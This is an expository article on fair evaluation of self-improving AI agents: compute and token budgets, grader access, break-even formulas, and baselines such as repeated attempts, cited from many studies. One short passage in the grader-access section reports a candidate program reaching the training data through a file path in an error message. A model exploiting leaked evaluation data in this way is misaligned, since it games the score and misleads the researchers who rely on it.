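# Comparing self-improving AI agents with static, memory, curation and swarm baselines at equal compute

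## What self-improving agents do and what they are compared with

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it work through a task in steps, such as running a command, reading the output, editing a file and trying again. A self-improving agent also uses its own attempts, and the feedback on them, to make lasting changes to its instructions, code, memory or model weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to I. J. Good and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Good wrote in 1966 that machines able to design more capable successors could set off an "intelligence explosion". Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites part of itself only once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Working agents can't produce such proofs, so builders of current systems let the agent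 make a change, measure the result, and keep the change if the score looks good enough.

A self-improving agent uses compute to test changes to itself, including changes that fail. Its builders could have used the same compute for something much simpler, such as letting the original agent try each task several times. Comparing the agent's scores before and after the upgrades doesn't show whether the simpler method would have done as well. A study of a self-improving agent therefore needs other arms (methods run under stated conditions) that use as much compute without the upgrades.

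### One round of the loop

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from a deliberately plain coding agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. One of its benchmarks was SWE-bench, where each task supplies a code repository and a description of a problem, and the agent has to change the code to fix the problem. The agent's language model dates from 2024 and its scores are out of date, but the paper still provides a good example of a round of self-improvement.

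1. **Attempt.** The agent works through a set of tasks. One complete run on one task is an attempt.
2. **Feedback.** Tests check the code that the agent produced, and each run leaves a log behind.
3. **Proposed change.** The agent analyses its logs and proposes one feature to add to itself. Suppose the logs show that it keeps damaging long files, because its editing tool can only replace a file as a whole. The proposal might then be a tool that replaces single lines. The agent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task, except that the repository it has to edit is its own.
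4. **Score.** The new version attempts 10 tasks, as a check that it can still edit code at all. Stronger versions go on to larger sets.
5. **Keep or reject.** The program discards versions that do not compile or can no longer edit code. The rest join an archive, from which it picks the parent of the next version.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 of these rounds. A version that scores worse than its parent can stay in their archive. The score matters mainly when new parents are chosen, since the choice favours versions with high scores and few descendants. Other loops are stricter. *CaliMem* (2026), whose loop adjusts a policy for choosing training data, keeps a change only if it beats the best score so far and otherwise reverts it.

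An agent consists of a model, which is the trained network that produces the text, and a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Ren and colleagues, who call the harness a "scaffold", write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the harness, split into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Self-improvement replaces this pair with a new one, computed from signals from the agent's own runs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, θ stays frozen and only Σ changes. Ren and colleagues treat temporary state separately, such as the plan and working notes for the current task, because it disappears when the task ends. An agent that reads an error message and repairs its own patch has changed only this temporary state. An upgrade is a change that the loop keeps and that affects later tasks.

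The grader is whatever scores an attempt. Here it is a set of unit tests, but elsewhere it can be reference answers or a second model acting as judge. Development tasks are the ones whose scores guide the loop. Held-out tasks have not been used to choose an upgrade, a checkpoint or a setting.

The improver is the part of the system that proposes upgrades. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is largely the same agent that fixes the bugs, so a better editing tool might help with both jobs, although the archive and the rule for picking parents stay as the researchers wrote them. *SelfSearch* (2026) separates the two roles; in one configuration, gpt-5.6-sol proposes the improvements and gpt-5.6-luna carries out the tasks. This separation affects which baseline is fair. If the improver runs on the stronger model, some of the gain may come from knowledge that model writes down for the weaker one, and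 a single page of instructions from the stronger model might convey it just as well.

### Five ways to get from 50% to 60%

In an invented example, a coding agent gets one attempt at each of 100 held-out tasks and solves 50. After twenty rounds of the self-improvement loop, the upgraded agent solves 60.

A self-improving agent may score higher simply because it makes more attempts. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the starting agent always solves 30, solves another 40 half the time, and never solves the remaining 30. With one attempt per task, it solves 30 + 20 = 50 on average. With two independent attempts per task and a grader that picks out a correct one, it solves 30 + 40 × ¾ = 60. If the self-improvement loop's main discovery was a harness rule to run the tests and start over if they fail, that rule is a real engineering improvement, but its benefit is the same as that of one extra attempt.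 The static baseline tests for this by keeping the starting model, harness and memory and spending the whole budget on attempts. *Hippo* (2026), which proposes a memory system, recommends direct retries as a baseline for future evaluations of self-evolving agents.

Stored experience is another possible explanation. Ten of the held-out tasks might come from repositories that the agent already worked in during the twenty rounds, and a few notes (which command runs the tests, which folder holds the configuration) might be enough to solve them. A memory baseline tests this with a static agent that can store and retrieve past experience but changes nothing else. *APEX* (2026) includes a very simple "Memory" arm, in which the agent accumulates raw transcripts of its earlier runs in its context, without distilling them, and loses the oldest ones as the context fills up.

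The loop also had data that the starting agent lacked. Suppose there were 200 development tasks with known solutions. A person or a script could have picked the 20 most instructive and put them in the prompt, summarized them in a page of advice, or trained the model on them once. This is a curation baseline, in which a fixed procedure selects data, examples or instructions and gives them to the agent without repeated upgrading.

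The loop may instead have produced a harness that runs three copies of the model, one to write the patch and two to criticise it. The question is then whether three unchanged copies of the starting agent, sharing the same total budget, would do as well. These unchanged copies are a swarm baseline, in which the agents may or may not communicate.

If the line-editing tool from the walk-through stops the agent from damaging files, the agent could solve ten more tasks in a single attempt each, with an empty memory and no other agents. This is what people usually mean by a better design. No baseline tests for it directly, so it has to be inferred by elimination, after the static, memory, curation and swarm arms have all had the same budget and fallen short. That inference is only as strong as the baselines. A memory arm with a clumsy retrieval method will lose to almost anything, so beating it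 is weak evidence of a better design.

A gain can also come from both design and extra attempts. Zhang and colleagues list better editing tools and peer-review mechanisms among the things their agent added to itself. The editing tools are design changes, and peer review has much in common with extra attempts. A gap of ten tasks in a hundred can also be partly luck, which calls for different remedies.

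### One system, two labels

Researchers do not agree on which of these systems are self-improving and which are baselines. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that learns from its past tasks. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded. The system then distils the attempt into short memory items, each with a title, a description and some content, and retrieves the relevant ones when a similar task comes up. The paper describes this as a way for agents to "self-evolve", and compares it with an agent that has no memory and with two other memory stores, one of past trajectories and one of workflows. *SkillOS* (2026) lists ReasoningBank as a baseline and classes it as a memory-augmented method. *Bridging Inference-Time Scaling and Episodic Memory with Action-Centric Graphs* (2026) also uses ReasoningBank as a baseline, but describes it as a "self-evolving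 loop".

Differing definitions account for part of this. Ren and colleagues count memory as part of the harness, so they treat a lasting change to memory that results from the agent's own runs as self-improvement. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) uses the term in its title but credits its gain to a separable memory layer, "not to a change in the agent itself". The other labels are also applied inconsistently. *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026) keeps the agent fixed and changes only a curated knowledge base. In *CaliMem*, the loop upgrades the selection of data, which sounds like a curation baseline. *APEX* includes EvoTest among its baselines, although EvoTest repeatedly revises an agent's prompt, memory and tools, and most people would call it self-improving.

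A workable way to distinguish self-improving agents from memory baselines is whether the system scores a change before keeping it. ReasoningBank simply adds new items to its store. Its judge scores the attempt that produced an item, but no step checks whether the item helps on later tasks, and the system never removes items. By this criterion it is a memory baseline, however good its items are. A system that measured performance with and without each new item and dropped the harmful ones would count as self-improving.

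Even so, the label matters less than a plain statement of what the loop adds to each rival:

- Over a static agent, it adds everything that persists from one task to the next.
- Over a memory baseline, it adds the power to change prompts, code or weights, together with the scoring that weeds out bad changes.
- Over a curation baseline it adds repetition, so that a later change can respond to the results of an earlier one.
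- Over a swarm of unchanged agents it adds lasting changes, since the swarm starts every task as it started the last.

When the self-improving system is itself a memory system, the memory arm has to be a simpler one, so the comparison tests a narrower addition. For example, one arm in *SkillOS* has the same prompt template and memory interface as the full system but lacks the reinforcement learning that trains the full system to manage its store. A win over that arm is evidence that the training helps. *SkillOS* uses a separate arm without memory to test whether the agent needs a memory at all.

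### Five claims, and which of them the baselines can test

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a survey of 114 studies, distinguishes five claims that "the agent improved itself" can mean and describes the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the four baselines contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Better product:** the final agent beats the starting agent | Scores of both on held-out tasks at the same deployment budget, from a grader that does not share the errors of the one that steered the loop | A direct test, and a test of the rival explanations |
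| **Accumulation:** performance rises over successive rounds | A held-out score for the version kept at each round | A check on whether the rise outpaces what the growing budget would buy anyway |
| **Repeatability:** the loop produces gains again when it starts afresh | Two or more complete reruns of the loop | A mark for each rerun to beat, but no substitute for the reruns |
| **Better improver:** a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | Both improvers applied to the same starting agent with the same budget | Nothing |
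| **Compounding:** the gains in the improver themselves grow | Repeated comparisons of improvers over a stated horizon, with the total cost | Nothing |

A study needs evidence only for the claims it makes. Gains can recur in every rerun without rising in every round, and a later improver can be better than an earlier one even if scores did not improve during the run. As Chen and colleagues point out, a loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the claims about product, accumulation and repeatability, and many useful systems work this way.

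The baselines therefore mainly test the product claim. A static agent with the same deployment budget is enough to test whether the final agent is better, and the memory, curation and swarm baselines help explain the improvement, if any. The baselines also serve as a control for accumulation. If a static agent's score also rises when it is given, at each round, as much compute as the loop has used so far, then a rising curve is weak evidence that upgrades build on one another.

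These comparisons cannot evaluate the improver, because none of the four baselines has one. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes a better system from a better procedure for improving systems. If J is measured performance, a system L′ performs better than L when J(L′) > J(L). An improvement procedure P′ is better than P when J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)), which means that P′ produces a better-performing system from the same starting system L₀ with the same resources. The first inequality can hold when the second does not. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) makes the same distinction and holds that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement.

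Zhang and colleagues assume that a higher benchmark score indicates a better ability to self-modify, because fixing bugs and rewriting one's own code are both programming. This is plausible, and a swap test could check it by running an earlier and a later improver from the same starting agent. Their main comparison uses two cut-down versions of the loop as baselines, one in which the starting agent makes all the modifications and one without the archive. These baselines help show which parts of the loop matter, but not whether plain retries would have done as well.

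### Why the budgets have to match

These comparisons can't be interpreted unless the systems have equal budgets. The search budget covers all compute used to find and choose upgrades, including failed candidates and scoring. The deployment budget is the compute the agent may use on each new task once the upgrades are fixed. The invented agent that rose from 50 to 60 by making a second attempt gains ten points over a starting agent with one attempt, but nothing over a starting agent with two. When budgets differ, the difference in scores combines the effect of the upgrades with the effect of the extra compute, and that one number isn't enough to separate them. Unequal budgets can also hide a real gain, for example when the upgraded agent is compared with a swarm that uses five times as many tokens. *EvoMAS* (2026), which evolves teams of agents, addresses the problem by making its baselines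 use the evolved system's full token budget, either by calling the agent repeatedly or by running several independent copies and having a model judge choose among their results.

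## Measuring the budget and making it equal

The token-matching rule in *EvoMAS* works only after the researchers have decided which tokens to count, and tokens are just one of the resources a loop uses.

### What belongs in the account

An account of the search budget should list:

- every attempt on a task, including attempts by versions that the loop later discarded
- the input and output tokens of every model call, including the improver's calls, with cached input on a separate line
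- every grader call, even when the candidate crashed or timed out
- any training of model weights, along with the cost of generating the training data
- human work during the run, such as repairing a broken agent
- elapsed time, and the processors that the run reserved

A swarm also has to pay for the messages its agents exchange.

Even the number of attempts can be hard to determine. *AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that enters data-science competitions by launching one coding agent after another, each of which can inherit the working folder of an earlier one. Each agent is prompted to run three scored experiments, for a nominal total of 180 per competition. But an agent that inherits a folder first reruns the best configuration there, and this rerun doesn't count towards the three. Some runs also stopped early, so the actual number per competition ranged from 52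 to 253.

Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, whose agents write and refine a program for a single problem such as packing items into bins, count evaluations at the evaluator itself. One of their baselines, OpenEvolve, sometimes gets a reply from the model that contains no usable change to the program. That reply costs tokens but never leads to an evaluation, so a count of model calls and a count of evaluations give different totals. (Neither AgentGA nor AgenticEvolve upgrades the agent itself. Both search for a better solution to one problem, but they run up the same kinds of cost as a self-improvement loop.)

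Reused work is also easy to leave out of the budget. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) starts from HyperAgents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the agent can also edit its improver. It adds a forecasting program that predicts the result of a proposed change on each task before the loop tests it. A poor forecast sends the proposal back for one revision. The paper's token counts include the forecasts and the work of improving the forecasting program. They exclude the final evaluation on held-out tasks, which is reasonable because that evaluation doesn't guide the search.

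In one experiment, however, the researchers took a forecasting program that had evolved on paper review and robotics and used it in five runs on mathematical grading. The 104.15 million tokens reported per run appear to cover only the grading runs. A run on paper review and robotics used 140.61 million tokens on average, and dividing that among the five grading runs would add about 28 million tokens to each. For comparison, the matched budget was only 69.36 million tokens, and the transferred program's advantage over a fresh one was 2.3%. The researchers also chose the transferred program by hand, partly because it had fewer domain-specific rules.

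Researchers can't convert this kind of human work into tokens, but they can log it and offer every arm the same help. They can also decide in advance when someone may step in, so that they are less tempted to help the arm they hope will win. Peng and colleagues, for example, repeated a run only after an infrastructure failure.

### What each unit leaves out

Attempts are the easiest unit of budget to count, but giving each arm the same number favours the arm whose attempts are longest. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared agent frameworks with success rates between 85% and 96.7% and found that OpenClaw used 31.2 times as many tokens as GenericAgent on one task.

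Arms given the same allowance of attempts may not use all of it, as happened in AgentGA. To test whether the paper's relay of fresh agents was necessary, Tan and colleagues gave the whole allowance to a single agent and changed only one line of its prompt, to ask for 180 attempts instead of 3. On one competition the agent stopped after 29. Across the 16 competitions, 14 agents quit before using 90% of the allowance, after a median of 22.5 scored experiments. A third arm kept the relay but started every agent from scratch.

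| Arm | Allowance per competition | Scored experiments, all 16 competitions | Model cost | Share of human teams beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 180 | 694 | $7.49 | 61.20% |
| Relay, every agent from scratch | 180 | 4,007 | about $74 | 67.25% |
| AgentGA, with inherited folders | 180 | 3,286 | about $155 | 71.13% |

Tan and colleagues describe the comparison with the single agent as "matched in allowance, not in compute". AgentGA spent 20.7 times as much as the single agent, and the 95% interval for its ten-point lead runs from −0.97 to 22.36. Stopping early is a weakness that matters to anyone planning to use an agent, but 11 of the 14 agents that quit had found their best result in the last fifth of their experiments, so they were probably still improving. A few lines of control code could have relaunched them until the money ran out.

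The arm that starts every agent from scratch does roughly this. It recovered six of the ten points on a little under half of AgentGA's dollar budget, though it had a larger budget in experiments. The remaining four points could come from the inherited folders or from the extra $81 AgentGA spent. From the second iteration on, the best score improved in 75.0% of AgentGA's iterations but in only 15.5% of the other arm's, which is some evidence that the folders made the difference. Doubling the other arm's dollar budget would probably have raised its score little.

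Counting tokens accounts for the difference between long and short attempts. Jiang and colleagues prefer tokens to step counts, because one step can contain far more reasoning than another, and to elapsed time, which depends on the hardware. But tokens don't have a fixed price. In the coding runs of Xie and colleagues, o3-mini solves the tasks while Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes changes and makes the forecasts. The budget adds the two models' tokens, so two arms with the same total can cost quite different amounts.

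Caching makes this worse, because an agent usually resends its whole conversation to the model at every step, and providers charge less for the part they have already processed. In the heuristic-design runs of Peng and colleagues, 99% of AgenticEvolve's input tokens came from the cache. All three models had a list price of $0.15 per million input tokens, but a million cached tokens cost $0.003 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, $0.016 with Qwen3.8-Flash and $0.03 with GLM-5.3-Flash. With 99% of the input cached, a million input tokens cost about $0.0045 with DeepSeek and $0.031 with GLM, seven times as much. Applying the list price to all input would overstate DeepSeek's input cost by a factor of more than 30. Cached input should still be counted, since it made up about a third of AgenticEvolve's cost with DeepSeek and about four fifths with the other two models.

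The choice of unit can change which arm appears to use more compute. AgenticEvolve sent 24 to 164 times as many input tokens as OpenEvolve. But with DeepSeek, OpenEvolve produced 15,000 to 27,000 output tokens per request, compared with about 1,000 for AgenticEvolve, and a bin-packing run cost $3.06 with OpenEvolve and $1.08 with AgenticEvolve. With GLM, the run cost $0.69 with OpenEvolve and $4.48 with AgenticEvolve. A result reported in dollars therefore depends on one provider's prices. If a paper reports uncached input, cached input and output tokens separately, readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

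Processor hours are an incomplete measure in a different way. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) present a loop that resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine but chooses parents by how well their descendants have performed. They allowed each method 800 evaluations, each a single attempt, and reported the processor hours each method reserved.

| Method | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified: hours | Score | Polyglot: hours | Score |
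|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 517 | 56.7% | 347 | 30.5% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 1,231 | 53.3% | 2,385 | 27.1% |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | did not finish | 50.0% | 572 | 25.4% |

Part of the saving comes from scheduling. The Huxley-Gödel Machine separates the creation of new versions from their evaluation, and each processor starts another step as soon as it finishes the last one. The time a reserved processor spends waiting for a model to reply counts toward the hours, so better scheduling can reduce the hours without reducing token use. The limit of 800 evaluations doesn't cover proposals for new versions. On SWE-bench, proposals ran on GPT-5 and evaluations on the cheaper GPT-5 mini, so a method that creates more versions can cost more for the same number of evaluations.

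The figures can still help someone who rents processors choose between these loops, but they are a weak guide to total compute. On SWE-bench, the lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks out of 60, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent ran into repeated errors after 360 evaluations, so its score reflects less than half the budget.

Limits on elapsed time tend to favour static agents and swarms, because independent attempts can run at once, while a self-improving agent has to wait for the results of one round before starting the next. Researchers who report hours should say how many attempts ran in parallel.

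### Equal access to the grader

Two arms can use the same amount of compute and still get very different feedback. They also need equal access to the grader, which means matching the number of calls, what each call returns, and whether the agent can see the result before it has to submit an answer.

In *RoboPhD*, Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026) treat evaluations as the scarce resource. They gave each of three methods for improving agents a budget of 1,500 evaluations, with the same scores and diagnostic output for each problem. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles with only 400 training problems, that many evaluations can cost up to $375 at the cap of $0.25 per problem. Other tasks may need a person to judge each answer.

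Each method could then divide the evaluations in its own way. GEPA tries each candidate on 3 examples and checks the promising ones on another 100 to 200, so it fully checks about 7 to 13 candidates. RoboPhD has no separate validation step and runs three agents on 20 examples per round, for about 21 rounds. Both get the same feedback per evaluation, so the comparison is partly meant to test this difference in strategy. The improvers were less equal. All used Claude Opus 4.6, but GEPA called it through an API, while RoboPhD and the third method, Autoresearch, ran it inside Claude Code, where it could edit files and run commands.

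An agent can also build its own substitute for the grader. The agents in AgenticEvolve may run experiments between formal evaluations, and these experiments don't count as evaluations. In one set of problems, the agent had to recover an equation from data, and it had the same training data as the evaluator, so it could score its candidates privately. Over twelve problems it used 316 formal evaluations, while a version without experiments used 3,988. Much of the scoring had moved into the uncounted experiments. In the bin-packing task, the test instances were hidden, but the agents generated similar ones by following the task description.

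An arm that sees full error messages has better access than one that sees only a score, even when both make the same number of calls. In an early run by Peng and colleagues, a candidate program reached the training data through a file path in an error message. They then cut the feedback down to the type and location of an error, and repeated the affected arm.

On held-out tasks, extra attempts help the static agent little unless it can choose among them well. In the invented example, a second attempt raised the starting agent from 50 tasks to 60 only because a grader picked the correct answers. Choosing between its two answers at random would leave it at 50. If it could check its first answer before trying again, it would retry only the 50 failures and reach 60 with 150 attempts instead of 200. Every arm should therefore have the same tests on held-out tasks, and none should see the reference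 answers used for final scoring until it has submitted.

### Three questions about cost

"Equal budgets" can refer to three different comparisons, and a result for one may not carry over to the others.

The narrowest comparison is of performance at an equal deployment budget, excluding the compute used for the search. It is the right one for someone who receives the finished agent for free.

A second comparison holds the search budget equal to test whether the loop was a good use of it. Chen and colleagues describe the baseline as the gain available from the same compute without recursion. Their examples are choosing the best of many samples, running an improver that never changes for the same number of proposals, and running a larger search with the initial system. The studies of RoboPhD and the Huxley-Gödel Machine compare optimisation methods at an equal number of evaluations, so their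 results are relevant here only to the choice between loops.

The third question is whether the results justify the total compute, which depends on how many tasks the agent will handle and how much a solved task is worth. An upgraded agent can beat the starting agent at equal deployment budgets and still not justify the compute used in the search if it handles too few tasks.

### Spreading the search cost over later tasks

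Suppose a search costs S, the upgraded agent costs c per task, and N tasks follow. Using the upgraded agent then costs S + cN in total. A static agent with the same total budget may spend

b = c + S/N

on each task. If one attempt by the static agent costs a, it can make b/a attempts per task.

In this example, S = $2,000 and c = a = $0.50. With N = 100, the search cost is $20 per task, so the static agent may spend $20.50 on each task and make 41 attempts. With N = 10,000, the search cost is only $0.20 per task, and the static agent gets an average of 1.4 attempts, or a second attempt on four tasks in ten. The table shows the results for the invented agent, assuming that a grader picks out a correct answer when there is one. The upgraded agent solves 60% of tasks in every case.

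| Tasks that follow (N) | Static budget per task | Attempts per task | Static agent solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20.50 | 41 | 70% |
| 1,000 | $2.50 | 5 | 69% |
| 4,000 | $1.00 | 2 | 60% |
| 10,000 | $0.70 | 1.4 | 54% |

An objection to equal total budgets is that they punish investments that pay off later. This is true if researchers charge the whole search to a benchmark of 100 tasks when the agent will go on to handle 10,000. The formula avoids this by charging each task only its share. In the example, the upgrade loses badly over 100 tasks, draws level at 4,000 and wins after that. The objection is therefore an argument about N, and researchers can answer it by stating the N they have in mind or by reporting the break-even point. If the static agent needs k attempts per task to match the upgraded agent, the break-even point is

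N* = S/(ka − c).

With k = 2, the break-even point is $2,000/$0.50, or 4,000 tasks. If the agent can check its first answer before deciding whether to try again, k falls to 1.5 and the break-even point doubles to 8,000 tasks. Whether the search was worth its cost can therefore depend on grader access alone.

By the same numbers, second attempts cost $50 per 100 tasks and solve 10 more, or $5 per additional solved task. The upgrade also solves 10 more per 100 tasks, but each costs $20,000/N, which is $200 when N is 100 and $2 when N is 10,000. If N is 10,000 and a solved task is worth $3, the upgrade is worth buying but second attempts on every task are not. At the same N, neither is worth buying if a solved task is worth $1.

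Upgrades can also make an agent cheaper to run. When Jiang and colleagues had GenericAgent repeat the same task, its token use fell by about 68%. If a loop achieved the same saving on new tasks and cost fell in proportion, c would drop from $0.50 to $0.16. At N = 10,000, the static agent would then have a budget of $0.36 per task, less than the price of a single attempt. This case is optimistic, because savings are harder to achieve on new tasks than on repeated ones. An upgrade might also raise c, for example by adding a round of peer review. Researchers should therefore measure c after the upgrades instead of assuming that it stays the same.

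N should be the number of tasks the agent will handle before the upgrades stop being useful, which is hard to know. A new model may make a harness upgrade unnecessary. Wang and colleagues moved their evolved agent from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5, and it solved 48.8% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks that did not overlap with its development tasks, about the same as a leading human-designed agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet. This is encouraging, but measuring how much of the improvement carried over would also require the starting agent's score on GPT-5.

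S should also include all the compute used to produce the deployed agent. If a team ran the loop three times and kept the best result, S is the total compute for all three runs.

### Score-against-budget curves

The difference measured at one matched budget can depend heavily on which budget is chosen. In AgenticEvolve's job-shop task, where the program decides which job a machine should take next, the version without experiments makes progress on a small budget in its first few submissions, while the full system is still using its budget on experiments. With Qwen, the full system catches up near the budget used by a completed run without experiments. With DeepSeek and GLM, it catches up at a higher budget. Matching at a small budget would therefore favour the version without experiments, while matching at a large budget would favour the full system.

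Peng and colleagues plot each arm's quality against formal evaluations and, separately, against model cost. The full system takes the lead within the first ten evaluations on both tasks with every model. At equal cost, its lead over OpenEvolve holds with DeepSeek and Qwen but nearly disappears with GLM on bin packing. Its bin-packing lead over the version without experiments holds at equal cost with every model. However, a complete run of the full system costs about 2.6 to 13 times as much as one without experiments, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether the version without experiments could catch up if it kept submitting programs until it had spent the same amount.

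Xie and colleagues reduce each curve to one number, the normalised area under it:

AUBC = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ F(x) dx

Here B is the budget and F(x) is the best score the search has found after using x of it. The area is larger when the search finds good agents early. A generation is one new version of the agent. Over 40 generations of coding, the median area was 0.306 with the forecasting program and 0.210 for HyperAgents, a lead of 46%. When both had the same budget of 44.21 million tokens, the lead shrank to 10.9%.

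The lead shrank because the amount of compute used per generation varies. Complete runs with the forecasting program used 170.22 million tokens on average, compared with 49.45 million for HyperAgents. Forecasts and revisions account for some of the difference, and the testing rule probably does too, since a new version has to solve at least 4 of 10 preliminary tasks before it attempts the rest of the 60. In the median run, 45% of versions passed this check with the forecasting program, compared with 5% in HyperAgents, so the forecasting program also received more testing per generation. The paper's held-out gains, 13.25 percentage points with the forecasting program and 5.42 with HyperAgents, come from the complete runs, in which the forecasting program used more than three times as many tokens.

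The area under the curve can rank two methods in the opposite order from their final scores. A method that reaches 0.5 after a tenth of the budget and then stops improving has an area of 0.45. One that scores 0 until halfway through the budget and then reaches 0.6 has an area of 0.30, although it ends with the better agent. Someone who plans to run the search to the end would want the second method, which is clear from the full curve but not from the area.

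Curves can mislead when one arm stops early. In another comparison, Xie and colleagues set the budget at 145.79 million tokens, about three times what a HyperAgents run uses, and extended HyperAgents' last score as a flat line to the end. The flat part reflects the experimenters' stopping rule, and HyperAgents might have kept improving if it had kept running. The fairer baseline in that comparison is an arm that revises every proposal once without seeing a forecast. The forecasting program's median lead over that arm was only 3.9% at the matched budget, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

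The vertical axis of a curve should show, for each budget, the held-out score of the version the loop would have returned if it had stopped there, rather than its development score. Tan and colleagues submitted each successive best version from one AgentGA run to the competition's leaderboard after the search had finished. Across these versions, the development score rose by 10.0%, while the share of human teams beaten fell from 31.5% to 26.0%.

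## Comparing with a static agent that spends the whole budget on attempts

Researchers can give the static agent one attempt at each held-out task, which produces only the "before" score, or let it make repeated attempts with as much compute as the self-improvement loop used. Only the second comparison tests whether the loop was a better use of compute than repeated attempts.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) argues against scores that count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, because an engineer runs a coding agent once on a task and needs it to work. This fairly describes how people use agents, but a single run can contain many attempts. A short script could start the static agent five times, test the results and return one, and the engineer would see only one run. The objection is stronger when there is no grader to choose among the attempts.

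### Parallel sampling and sequential refinement

A static agent can make its attempts in parallel or one after another. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes both procedures for a budget of k attempts per task.

Parallel sampling works like this:

1. Start the agent k times on the same task, each time in a fresh environment and with no access to the other attempts.
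2. Let every attempt run to its end.
3. Return one result. If there is a grader, return any result that passes. If there is none, show the results to the model and ask it to choose the best.

Sequential refinement spends the same budget in a chain:

1. Run the agent once.
2. Summarise the attempt. If there is a grader, add its verdict.
3. Run the agent again with the summary in its prompt.
4. Repeat until k attempts are used up. With a grader, return an attempt that passed. Without one, return the last attempt.

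An agent that refines its work in this way is still static, because the summaries disappear when the task ends. Parallel attempts can all make the same mistake, because none of them uses the results of the others. In a chain, the agent can carry a wrong idea from one attempt to the next, and without a grader it may replace a correct answer with a worse one.

### How much k attempts can buy

Suppose the agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

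1 − (1 − p)^k.

This has to be calculated for each task and then averaged, because p differs between tasks. In the table's example, half the tasks have p = 0.9, the other half have p = 0.1, and the grader is perfect. The last column shows the incorrect result of putting the average p of 0.5 into the formula.

| Attempts (k) | Easy half solved | Hard half solved | All tasks | Formula with p = 0.5 |
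|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 59% | 75% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 41% | 70% | 97% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 65% | 83% | 99.9% |

So five attempts raise this agent from 50% to about 70% without any upgrade. If it can stop at the first success, it uses an average of 2.6 attempts per task.

The upgraded agent should get several attempts too, because upgrades with the same single-attempt score can perform differently over several attempts. In this example, two different upgrades could each raise the single-attempt score from 50% to 55%. The first raises p on the easy tasks from 0.9 to 1. With five attempts its advantage disappears, because the static agent already solves nearly all of those tasks. The second raises p on the hard tasks from 0.1 to 0.2. With five attempts the upgraded agent then solves 84% of all tasks, and its lead grows from 5 points to 13. If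 a loop is meant to make an agent capable of things it could hardly do before, a comparison at one attempt can understate its value.

Upgrades also change the price of an attempt. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, derive a simple way to take this into account. If an attempt costs c dollars, a budget of C dollars buys C/c attempts, and the logarithm of the probability that they all fail is (C/c) × ln(1 − p). For a budget much larger than the price of one attempt, the best method is therefore the one with the highest value of

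−ln(1 − p)/c.

On a hard task in the example, a static agent with p = 0.1 and c = $0.50 has a value of 0.211 per dollar. An upgraded agent with p = 0.2 and c = $1.00 has a value of 0.223 per dollar, so it is a slightly better buy. If the upgraded agent costs $1.10 per attempt, its value falls to 0.203, and the money is better spent on extra attempts by the static agent. The rule applies to one task at a time and assumes that a grader can recognise a success. On the easy tasks, an upgrade that doubles the price and leaves p at 0.9 wastes money.

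### Fresh attempts or repairs

Before today's self-improving agents existed, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones. Language models wrote short Python programs, which were run against unit tests. When a program failed, the model received the error message, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a corrected version. The baseline wrote the same number of programs, all from scratch, and used the same tests.

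Whether repair beat fresh sampling depended on how the budget was split between initial programs and repairs. On a set of 300 programming problems, GPT-4 wrote 10 initial programs and one repair of each, and its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh samples. With 2 initial programs and 10 repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh samples. More variety in the initial programs helped more than extra repairs of the same few. Counting programs slightly favors repair because it leaves out the tokens used for explanations, but Olausson and colleagues found the same trends when they counted tokens.

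Repair seems to have been limited mainly by diagnosis. When a stronger model wrote the explanations, repair beat fresh samples at every budget tested. In a small study with 40 failed GPT-4 programs and 16 human participants, 33.3% of GPT-4's repairs passed when it followed its own explanations and 52.6% when it followed human ones. Current models are much better at debugging than these older ones, but a self-improvement loop still depends on diagnosis, since its improver has to work out from failed attempts what to change.

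Fresh attempts can still outperform a much newer and more elaborate method. Dong and Shigida tested 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. One arm called a model repeatedly, and each call produced a complete solution. Another ran SWE-agent, a coding agent that can run and debug its programs in a terminal, with a limit of $2 per problem. A third split the same $2 among three independent agent runs. A problem counted as solved if the site's judge accepted any of an arm's solutions. Repeated calls solved more problems than either agent arm at every budget, whether measured by cost or by number of calls.

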